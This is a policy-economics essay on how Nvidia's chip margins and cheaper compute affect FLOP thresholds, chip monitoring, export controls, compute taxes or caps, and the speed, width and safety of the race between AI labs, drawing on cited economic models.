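Cheaper compute also changes what the developers below a threshold can do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects. The access effect is that a model with a given level of performance costs less to train, so more developers can afford one. The performance effect is that every developer can train a better model with the same budget. They write a model's performance as

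p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested in training compute, f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. A lower margin at Nvidia changes only f_h, while better algorithms change f_a. Together, cheaper hardware and better algorithms reduced the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

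Suppose a developer has a fifth of the money it needs to reach a FLOP threshold, and its budget stays the same. If compute per dollar grows 41% a year, the developer will reach the threshold in 4.7 years. If a fall in Nvidia's margin also gives it 1.28 times as much compute for the same money, it will get there about nine months sooner.

The margin matters less for reaching a given capability, because algorithms improve too. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year. With cheaper hardware as well, a given capability becomes nearly five times cheaper each year. At that rate, the same developer could afford it after about 12 months, or about 10 with the lower margin (own calculation, assuming the developer has access to the improved algorithms).

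FLOP thresholds don't account for improvements in algorithms. Each year, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP can do more than one trained with the same compute the year before, even if chip prices never change. A regulator that wanted to keep the threshold at a constant level of capability would have to lower it as algorithms improved.

Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, because the performance effect keeps them ahead while access spreads. Governments then have some time to prepare before other developers catch up. At the rates above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 17 months behind. If the price of compute fell by a factor of 1.28 for both, both would reach a given capability about two months earlier, so the gap would stay the same. If the leader trained on its own chips and only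 the follower benefited, the gap would shrink to about 15.5 months (own calculation, assuming constant budgets).

Pilz and colleagues also describe cases in which followers catch up completely. Once a task is nearly solved, as with reading handwritten digits, more compute gains the leader little, but cheaper compute still helps everyone else catch up. Overseeing the largest developers is then no longer enough, and governments have to rely more on defences such as better cybersecurity. Some dangers, particularly in biology, may be much easier to create than to defend against.

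### Would more chip designers weaken monitoring?

Regulators would keep their main points of control even if competition among chip designers increased. TSMC knows how many wafers it makes for each customer, and the memory makers know how much high-bandwidth memory they sell. Designers and server builders know who bought the chips, and cloud companies know who rents them. If AMD, Google and Amazon took business from Nvidia, a regulator that wanted sales records would need them from four large designers instead of mainly one. TSMC's records would still include nearly all of the chips, because all four designers use its three-nanometre process.

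High-bandwidth memory could provide a second check, because every leading accelerator needs it. If designers reported too few chips for the amount of memory they had bought, a regulator would know that some chips had not been reported.

AI chips are no longer a small part of advanced chip production. Sastry and colleagues estimated that they made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022. By 2026, AI was expected to take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's N3 process. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is a share of chips and the second is a share of wafers on a single process. But a rule for AI chips now affects most of TSMC's most valuable business, so TSMC would have more to lose from a badly designed one.

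Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which would record who owns each chip and any later change of ownership. The registry would work with several chip designers if they all numbered and reported their chips in the same way.

Location checks would need more cooperation. In one design, a chip answers a message from a server at a known place, using a secret key to prove its identity. The reply can't travel faster than light, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Each designer would have to protect its keys and write its own software, and a buyer who wanted to avoid the checks might choose the designer whose checks were weakest. Governments could prevent this by requiring a common standard. Governments might have less need for location checks on TPUs in Google's own data centers, because Google controls where those chips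 go.

A growing number of cloud companies may be a bigger problem for these rules than a growing number of chip designers. Nvidia's financial support has helped many of these cloud companies expand. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that a developer could split one large training run among several providers so that none of them saw the whole run. To detect this, the providers would have to share information. New training methods make splitting a run easier because they need far less communication between sites, sometimes 500 times less.

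Compute still matters, because a divided run needs about as many operations as an undivided one. Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, and export controls to remain useful. When they wrote, volunteers and start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, and those models performed worse than others of the same size.

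Competition among foundries would weaken control more than competition among designers would. If Intel or Samsung took a large share of advanced AI chips from TSMC, regulators could still get records from them, since Intel is based in the United States and Samsung in an allied country. But the United States and its allies could neither see nor restrict a complete supply chain in China.

### Export controls and Chinese prices

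US export controls are the strictest use of the chip supply chain to regulate compute so far. They raise the cost of compute in China because developers there can't simply order the best chips. Sastry and colleagues describe Chinese buyers turning to smuggled chips, weaker chips that the controls don't cover, and cloud services abroad. Each of these options adds cost or lowers performance.

If Nvidia's margin fell, smuggled chips would become cheaper, but Chinese developers would become less competitive with foreign rivals. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 outside China and smuggling adds $15,000, so a Chinese buyer pays 38% more than a foreign rival. If Nvidia halved its price, the Chinese buyer would pay $35,000, which is 36% less than before but 75% more than the rival would pay (own calculation with invented prices). The controls would then do more to preserve the American lead and less to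 keep China from reaching a particular capability. In a worldwide shortage, the resale price might not fall at all, even if Nvidia charged less.

High prices in China also help Chinese chipmakers, who can sell worse chips when buyers have no good alternative. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions strengthen the incentive to build a separate supply chain, even though that would be very hard. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, add that scarce chips pushed Chinese developers toward efficiency, with DeepSeek's models as their main example. DeepSeek's methods reduced the cost of training and running models, but all developers have reason to cut those costs, so one company's success can't show how much the controls contributed.

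The US government has also begun to take a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, giving the government 25% of the sale price reduces Nvidia's gross profit from $75 to $50. Nvidia would have to charge $133 to earn $75 again, but it would lose customers. In the earlier invented example of a monopolist, the most profitable price rises only from $40,000 to about $41,700, and sales fall from 3 million chips to 2.8 million. Gross profit falls from $90 billion to $60 billion, and the government receives about $30 billion (own calculation).

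The government's share would therefore come mostly out of Nvidia's margin and add little to Chinese prices. If the government capped the number of chips so tightly that Nvidia could already charge the most buyers would pay, the price wouldn't change at all. The arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales, which conflicts with the purpose of export controls.

### Nvidia's margin as a tax

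For a developer, Nvidia's margin works much like a tax. Based on SemiAnalysis's breakdown, a data center costs as much when Nvidia's margin is 75% as it would with a 50% margin plus a 28% tax.

Most of Nvidia's margin goes to its shareholders, whereas a government could spend tax revenue on safety research or on compute for universities. The margin also isn't based on risk. A company training a small medical model pays it at the same rate as a company training one of the world's largest models, or at a higher rate if the larger company gets a discount. Google, one of the richest developers, avoids the margin when it trains on TPUs. A tax on operations could apply to every type of chip and exempt small runs.

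Bornstein and Bedi survey several taxes of this kind, including a tax on FLOP, a tax on the tokens that companies sell, and an existing proposal to charge data centers $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. Under that proposal, a data center that drew a gigawatt all year would pay about $456 million, only about 5% of the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt of servers costs (our calculation).

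A tax on training FLOP would have to be much higher than Nvidia's markup to restrain the richest developers. Suppose the rate is $14 million per 10^26 FLOP, or 28% of the estimated cost on GB300, and the first 10^26 is exempt. A developer would owe $56 million for a run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the tax on such a run would be about 0.1% of its compute budget. Final training runs are too small a part of compute spending for a tax on them to have much effect, unless the rate rises steeply with the size of the run.

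A tax fixed in dollars would also become heavier as compute got cheaper. After three years of 41% annual improvement, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $18 million, and the $14 million tax would add 78% to that instead of 28%. Nvidia's margin, by contrast, is a percentage of the price, so it falls in dollars when the price does.

The proposal most closely connected to risk is a deposit. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that a developer could pay it in advance and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. This would give the developer a reason to be careful regardless of the price of compute. But a deposit can't compensate for a catastrophe, and a regulator would have to determine which model caused a problem.

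### A tax or a cap?

A government that wants less compute used for AI can tax it and let companies decide how much to use, or cap the amount and let the price adjust. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If the government knew exactly what compute was worth to companies, a tax and a cap could achieve the same result. When it doesn't know, the advantage of a tax over a cap is

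advantage = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here c is how quickly the cost of giving up one more unit of compute rises as companies give up more, b is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises as companies use more, and σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost. A tax is better when c is larger than b, because a cap set at the wrong level could be very expensive, while a cap is better when b is larger, because even slightly too much compute could be very harmful.

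The earlier demand table shows how much misjudging demand can matter. Suppose competing sellers charge $10,000 a chip and the government adds a $30,000 tax per chip, expecting buyers to take three million chips. If demand turns out to be twice as high, they buy six million. With a cap of three million instead of the tax, they still buy three million, but the price rises to $55,000 (own calculation).

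Errors of this size are realistic. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and a tax based on forecasts from 2025 would probably have restrained demand much less than intended. A cap based on the same forecasts would still have limited compute as intended, but it would have seriously hurt companies with good uses for more.

Harm seems more likely to rise steeply with the compute used for a single large model than with the industry's total compute. A slightly larger run might produce a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, but using another thousand chips for video recommendations won't. This weakens the case for a cap on total compute, which doesn't limit the largest run because a company can put a larger part of its allowance into one model. Thresholds for individual runs address this danger more directly, while taxes or caps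 on total compute are better suited to reducing energy use or slowing the whole industry.

A cap on chip purchases can also keep cheaper chips from increasing the total amount of compute. Suppose the cap permits three million chips, and buyers will pay $40,000 for the last one. If the chip costs $20,000, a permit to buy it is worth another $20,000. If Nvidia's competitors push the chip's price down to $10,000, the permit is worth $30,000, so the savings go to whoever receives the permits.

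The chip shortage of 2026 has had a similar effect, with suppliers and cloud companies collecting the money that permit holders would have received. A tax during such a shortage can raise revenue without reducing compute. If only two million chips are available and buyers will pay $50,000 for each, a $20,000 tax comes out of the sellers' profits. Over time, the tax would give them less reason to build factories.

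Sastry and colleagues consider a legal limit on the number of AI chips that companies can make each year. They expect it to raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute, and discourage investment in factories. It would also do little to control who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out. They doubt that higher prices would make chipmakers welcome a limit, because a company with Nvidia's market power can already charge close to its most profitable price.

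Their alternative is for governments to buy most of the leading chips at market prices, hold them in a reserve, and release them faster or slower depending on how well society was managing the risks. This would preserve the incentive to build factories, but chips lose value in storage. At the rate Cottier and colleagues estimated, $10 billion of chips would lose about $1.5 billion in six months (own calculation). A cut in Nvidia's margin would make the reserve cheaper to fill, although such a large buyer would push prices back up.

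Bornstein and Bedi's own proposal is a system of tradable permits for deploying AI, meant to reduce emissions and help academics and smaller companies. The result would depend on who got the permits. The simplest method, grandfathering, gives each company a fraction of what it used in the past:

permits = γ × past use

With γ at 0.9, a company that used 90 units gets 81, and one that used 10 gets 9. If the smaller company wants to grow to 30 units, it has to buy 21, perhaps from its larger competitor. Grandfathering would therefore turn an early lead in compute into a source of income. An auction would give that money to the government instead.

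Benchmarking, the most common method in existing emissions schemes, gives a company permits based on its output and a standard for efficient production. If the benchmark is one unit of compute per unit of output, a company that needs only 0.8 can sell its spare permits, which could help an efficient small company. But total compute can still grow as long as output can grow freely. Regulators would also need a fair way to compare a token from a small model with one from a frontier model. The proposal covers deployment, so it would do little to restrain training.

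### Are high prices a useful brake?

Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might prefer not to reduce Nvidia's margin. High prices apply in every country where Nvidia sells, require no new law, and keep some developers from training large models. Sastry and colleagues point out that slowing AI development could be justified if it is advancing faster than safety measures. Fewer large developers would also be easier to supervise, and dangerous capabilities would spread a little later.

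The margin on accelerators is a weak and poorly targeted way to slow AI development, though. Compared with a 50% margin, it has probably delayed frontier training by no more than a month or two in any year, and by almost nothing when chips were scarce. It probably holds back a university laboratory much more than OpenAI or Google. Universities do much of the research that checks companies' claims about safety, so the margin slows some work that a government would want to speed up.

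High chip prices act as a brake on AI scaling, but nobody can adjust that brake in response to evidence of danger. Nvidia sets its prices to make money and would cut them if competition required it, even if a government wanted to slow AI scaling at the time. High profits also attract rivals and pay for the development of faster chips, and both make compute cheaper later.

A better argument is that a sudden fall in prices could overwhelm regulators who had planned for fewer developers. If the number of companies above a FLOP threshold doubled in a year, an agency with a fixed staff could spend only half as much time on each. But the agency could raise the threshold, hire more people or concentrate on the largest models. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act already do some of this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue.

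## Would cheaper compute make the race faster or wider?

If Nvidia cut its prices, the race between AI developers would probably become slightly faster and somewhat wider. Leading labs could train larger models, labs behind them could reach any given level sooner, and labs that pay Nvidia's full margin could catch up with Google, which avoids that margin by using its own chips. But a lab catches up only if it gains more from the cut than the labs ahead of it. If Nvidia cut its margin to 50%, and compute became cheaper by the same proportion for every lab, they would all move forward by about two months and the gaps between them would stay the same.

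### Shares of the total

Suppose a lab's chance of leading equals its share of the compute that all competing labs use:

chance of leading = lab's compute ÷ all competing labs' compute

In a hypothetical race, labs A and B each spend $20 billion on compute, lab C spends $10 billion, and lab D has $8 billion to spend. B, C and D buy Nvidia's chips. A designs its own and pays 44% less for the same compute, which is SemiAnalysis's estimate for Google, so each dollar buys A 1.79 times as much. If a lab needs at least a quarter of the largest lab's compute to compete, D falls just short.

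The table shows each lab's chance of leading when compute gets 1.28 times cheaper, which is the effect of a 50% Nvidia margin (own calculation; some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding).

| | A | B | C | D | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present prices | 54% | 30% | 15% | – | 100 |
| Cheaper for every lab, including A | 54% | 30% | 15% | – | 128 |
| Cheaper for B alone | 50% | 36% | 14% | – | 109 |
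| Cheaper for Nvidia's customers, before D enters | 48% | 35% | 17% | – | 113 |
| Cheaper for Nvidia's customers, after D enters | 42% | 30% | 15% | 12% | 128 |

When all of Nvidia's customers get the price cut, B and C gain on A. D can then enter, because its compute has grown and A's hasn't. Once D enters, B and C return to their original shares, so D's 12% has in effect come from A. If A's costs had fallen too, the minimum compute needed to enter would have risen with A's compute, and D would have stayed out. This assumes that suppliers can deliver the extra chips. In a shortage, a lab can only gain compute that another buyer gives up.

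The model probably overstates the value of cheap chips because it makes the chance of leading proportional to compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a similar contest in which performance grows more slowly than compute. If performance grows with the square root of compute, as in one of the paper's examples, A's chance of leading at present prices is 44% instead of 54%.

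Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, bases the contest on arrival dates. In his main scenario, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. With equal budgets, A's cheaper chips put it about four months ahead of B at fivefold growth, which gives it odds of 1.4 to 1. This is lower than the share model's 1.8 to 1 because a cost advantage matters less when rivals can make up for it in a few months. A 50% Nvidia margin would lower the odds to 1.2 to 1 in Gan's model and 1.4 to 1 in the share model (own calculation).

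### When labs choose their budgets

Real labs decide how much to spend partly by looking at their rivals. In the standard economic model of such a contest, n identical labs compete for a prize worth V, and each buys compute until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar. Each lab then spends

spending per lab = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

The price of compute doesn't appear in the formula, so a lab that pays less per FLOP spends the same amount and gets more compute. Spending does change when another lab enters the race. With a prize of $144 billion (also invented), three labs spend $32 billion each, while four spend $27 billion each.

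| | Each lab's compute | All labs' compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs, present price | 100 | 300 |
| Three labs, compute 1.28 times cheaper | 128 | 384 |
| Four labs, compute 1.28 times cheaper | 108 | 432 |

If the price cut brings in a fourth lab, total compute rises by 44%, but each lab gets only 8% more. At fivefold growth, that brings the largest training runs forward by about half a month instead of 1.8 months. A wider race can therefore advance the frontier more slowly, even though the industry uses more chips.

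This conclusion depends on the prize staying fixed. Cheaper compute also makes finished models cheaper to run, which could enlarge the market labs are competing for. If the prize grew by a fifth, every lab would spend a fifth more.

Narrowing a cost gap also makes labs spend more. If a lab with A's costs competes for the same $144 billion against a lab that pays Nvidia's present price, each spends about $33 billion. If Nvidia's margin fell to 50%, each would spend about $35 billion, because the lab with expensive chips would have a better chance of winning, which gives both labs more reason to spend (own calculation).

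### Nvidia's interest in many buyers

Nvidia earns more when more labs compete. In the same contest, two labs would spend a total of $72 billion, and eight would spend $126 billion. With many buyers, Nvidia also depends less on any one of them, and a small lab is less likely to design its own chip.

But a general price cut would be an expensive way for Nvidia to attract another lab. If three labs spend $96 billion on its products, a 75% margin gives it $72 billion of gross profit. If cutting the margin to 50% brings in a fourth lab, sales rise to $108 billion but gross profit falls to $54 billion. If Nvidia instead keeps its prices unchanged and helps the fourth lab raise money, gross profit rises to $81 billion, so the help is worth giving if it costs less than $9 billion (own calculation, assuming the labs spend everything on Nvidia's products). This may be partly why Nvidia invests in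 labs and guarantees data-center leases but hasn't visibly lowered its prices.

Nvidia's financing arguably widens the field, since some labs and neoclouds might not have found the money elsewhere. But Nvidia's margin makes it harder for those labs to compete with Google, because a lab paying Nvidia's prices would need 79% more money to match the compute that Google gets from its own chips.

High chip prices haven't kept the field from growing. According to the OECD, the number of developers at what it calls the AI economic frontier, which it defines by both quality and price, rose from two to eight in three years, while Nvidia's yearly gross margin was mostly above 70%. Developers typically stayed at that frontier for only a few months. Because price counts, a developer can reach it with a cheap model that took far less compute than the largest ones. The number of labs that can afford the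 largest training runs may have grown much less.

### Do large budgets keep their advantage?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will eventually get close to the leaders whatever the leaders spend. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls with effective compute C:

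loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the remaining distance to 1.7, so the large developer gains less and less from its growing budget. With these numbers, the gap between the two developers peaks after about 3.3 years and shrinks to less than half of its peak by the tenth year (calculated from their formula). With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

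A one-time price cut has little effect on this gap. If both developers get 1.28 times as much compute, the gap shrinks by just under 4%. If only the small developer does, it shrinks by about 8% at the peak (own calculation). Growth in hardware, algorithms and budgets matters far more over several years.

Small users can catch up faster by running models than by training them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. A user whose costs fall tenfold can run a model ten times as large, which would take about 100 times as much compute to train.

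Their evidence is mixed. Among models on a commercial leaderboard, those costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came closer to the best score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they considered the data inconclusive. Scores can also converge because the best models are near a test's maximum.

The argument applies best to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, or for training on data that models generate. In these cases, a larger budget can give a model new kinds of skill. Two models with nearly the same average loss can also differ in an important ability. When systems compete directly, even a slightly better one may win most of the time.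 *Meek Models* is therefore better evidence that ordinary users will get good models than that a small lab will win the race.

### Firms that adapt someone else's model

Most companies that sell AI products don't train large models. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study two competing firms that fine-tune a single provider's model by training it further on their own data. The provider first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for running the finished model. Each firm then decides how much data to use, and then sets the price of its product. More data makes the product better, but the provider's compute cost and the firm's cost of preparing the data both grow with the square of the amount of data.

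In this model, cheaper compute always raises the provider's profits and consumers' gains. It raises the two firms' profits only if compute was already fairly cheap, and lowers them if it was expensive. In their analysis of compute subsidies, which have the same effect, Qian and colleagues explain that the provider lowers its price for fine-tuning and the firms respond by using more data, which raises their data preparation costs. Their products improve and attract more customers, so the provider raises its price for running the model. When compute is expensive, the firms buy little fine-tuning, so its lower price saves them too little to cover these added costs.

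Much of this result depends on the assumption that a single provider has power over prices. If several developers offered similar models, a firm could threaten to switch if its provider raised prices, although moving a fine-tuned product to another model takes work. The analysis also assumes exactly two firms with identical costs, so it can't show whether cheaper compute would bring in new firms.

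If the model is right, much of the benefit of cheaper compute goes to consumers and to companies that own large models. Owning a large model then becomes more valuable, which gives labs another reason to spend heavily on the race.

### What a closer race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

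Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. It also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. At the point where gain and loss are equal,

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

so more teams and greater enmity both mean less safety. If every team knows every other's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. This table gives the probability of disaster when e is 0.5 (own calculation from their formulas).

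| What teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 8.1% | 19% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, as in the columns where μ is 6. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

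A price cut affects two of these quantities, the number of teams and the size of the leader's lead. It doesn't directly change how much rivals dislike each other or what they know. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the same cut for everyone adds an equal amount to every team's capability and leaves the lead unchanged. A cut that reaches only the second team shrinks the lead. When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a 20% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 gives 40%.

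*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that being behind in a short, simplified race led human players to make unsafe choices. Cheaper chips for followers might therefore make them more careful while putting more pressure on the leader. The finding came from exploratory analysis, and players risked only their own payoff, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt people outside the race.

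In most of the more recent models, more labs mean more risk. In Gan's main scenario, labs put 11% of their compute into making AI more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the maximum he allows, when there are four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when a fixed amount of resources is divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. In their model, powerful AI always arrives sooner when each firm gets more resources, but the risk can go up or down depending on the size of the market.

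Jensen and colleagues are the only ones here who include a price for compute. Their labs divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. For two identical labs, a lower price makes a disaster more likely only if

θ > α ÷ β

Here α measures how quickly safety improves with compute, β measures how quickly performance does, and θ measures how much harder more capable systems are to make safe. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all compute improves each lab's odds of avoiding disaster by 19% when θ is 0.5, but worsens them by 16% when θ is 1.5 (own calculation).

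Helping a weaker lab catch up is also risky when θ is high, because closely matched labs both cut corners on safety. A very large subsidy for one lab makes the race safer, since its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. These results assume that labs care only about winning, not about how soon they get a better model. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims numerically instead of proving them, and left out labs entering or leaving the race. Nobody knows θ well enough to say whether a cut in Nvidia's prices would make the race safer or riskier.

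### Restraint by choice and restraint by price

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

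Chip prices restrain labs far less than a binding agreement could. Gan models the period between AI that automates the engineering of machine learning and AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months. With 1.28 times as much compute, they would need about 16.7 months (own calculation, assuming the same share goes to capability research). A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the probability would still fall to 47%.

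These numbers describe a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. When he starts from 25%, the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%. Even so, the difference between a month and several years is large enough that considerable changes in the assumptions would not eliminate it.

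Labs that slow down by agreement can also put their chips to other uses. If all three labs cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 39%, it would delay them as much as a 28% rise in the price of compute. They could give the freed compute to customers or safety researchers. When a high price causes the delay, the money goes to Nvidia and its suppliers, and the labs have less compute for safety too.

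A high price has the advantage of restraining Nvidia's customers without requiring them to trust one another. When one lab pauses its training, as happened in August and September 2026, it risks losing ground. In Gan's main scenario, a month's pause lowers a lab's odds against each rival by about 7% if it pauses alone, but changes nobody's odds if every lab pauses. If one lab alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls by 27% of what the rule would achieve. But higher Nvidia prices would also restrain labs unequally, and would give Google a larger share of the contest.

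The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but sets no limit on the pace of development and no penalties for violations. Gan calculates that if every lab used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, and labs would race faster as their work became safer.

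Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful that companies could restrain themselves, because a disaster would end their profits too. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm is ahead of safety. Profits grow faster when both firms race than when both keep pace with safety, and the strategy of keeping pace requires the yearly risk of disaster from racing to be at least as large as that extra growth. For example, if profits grow by 4% a year when both race and 2% when both keep pace, the risk has to be at least 2% a year. If cheaper compute makes racing 10% faster and safety research doesn't speed up, the minimum rises to 2.4% (own calculation, assuming the risk is constant once a firm is ahead of safety).

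Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. Labs in a long race can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh are probably the better guide on this point. Cheaper compute would make disclosure more important, since a lab could build a larger lead in the months before its rivals found out.
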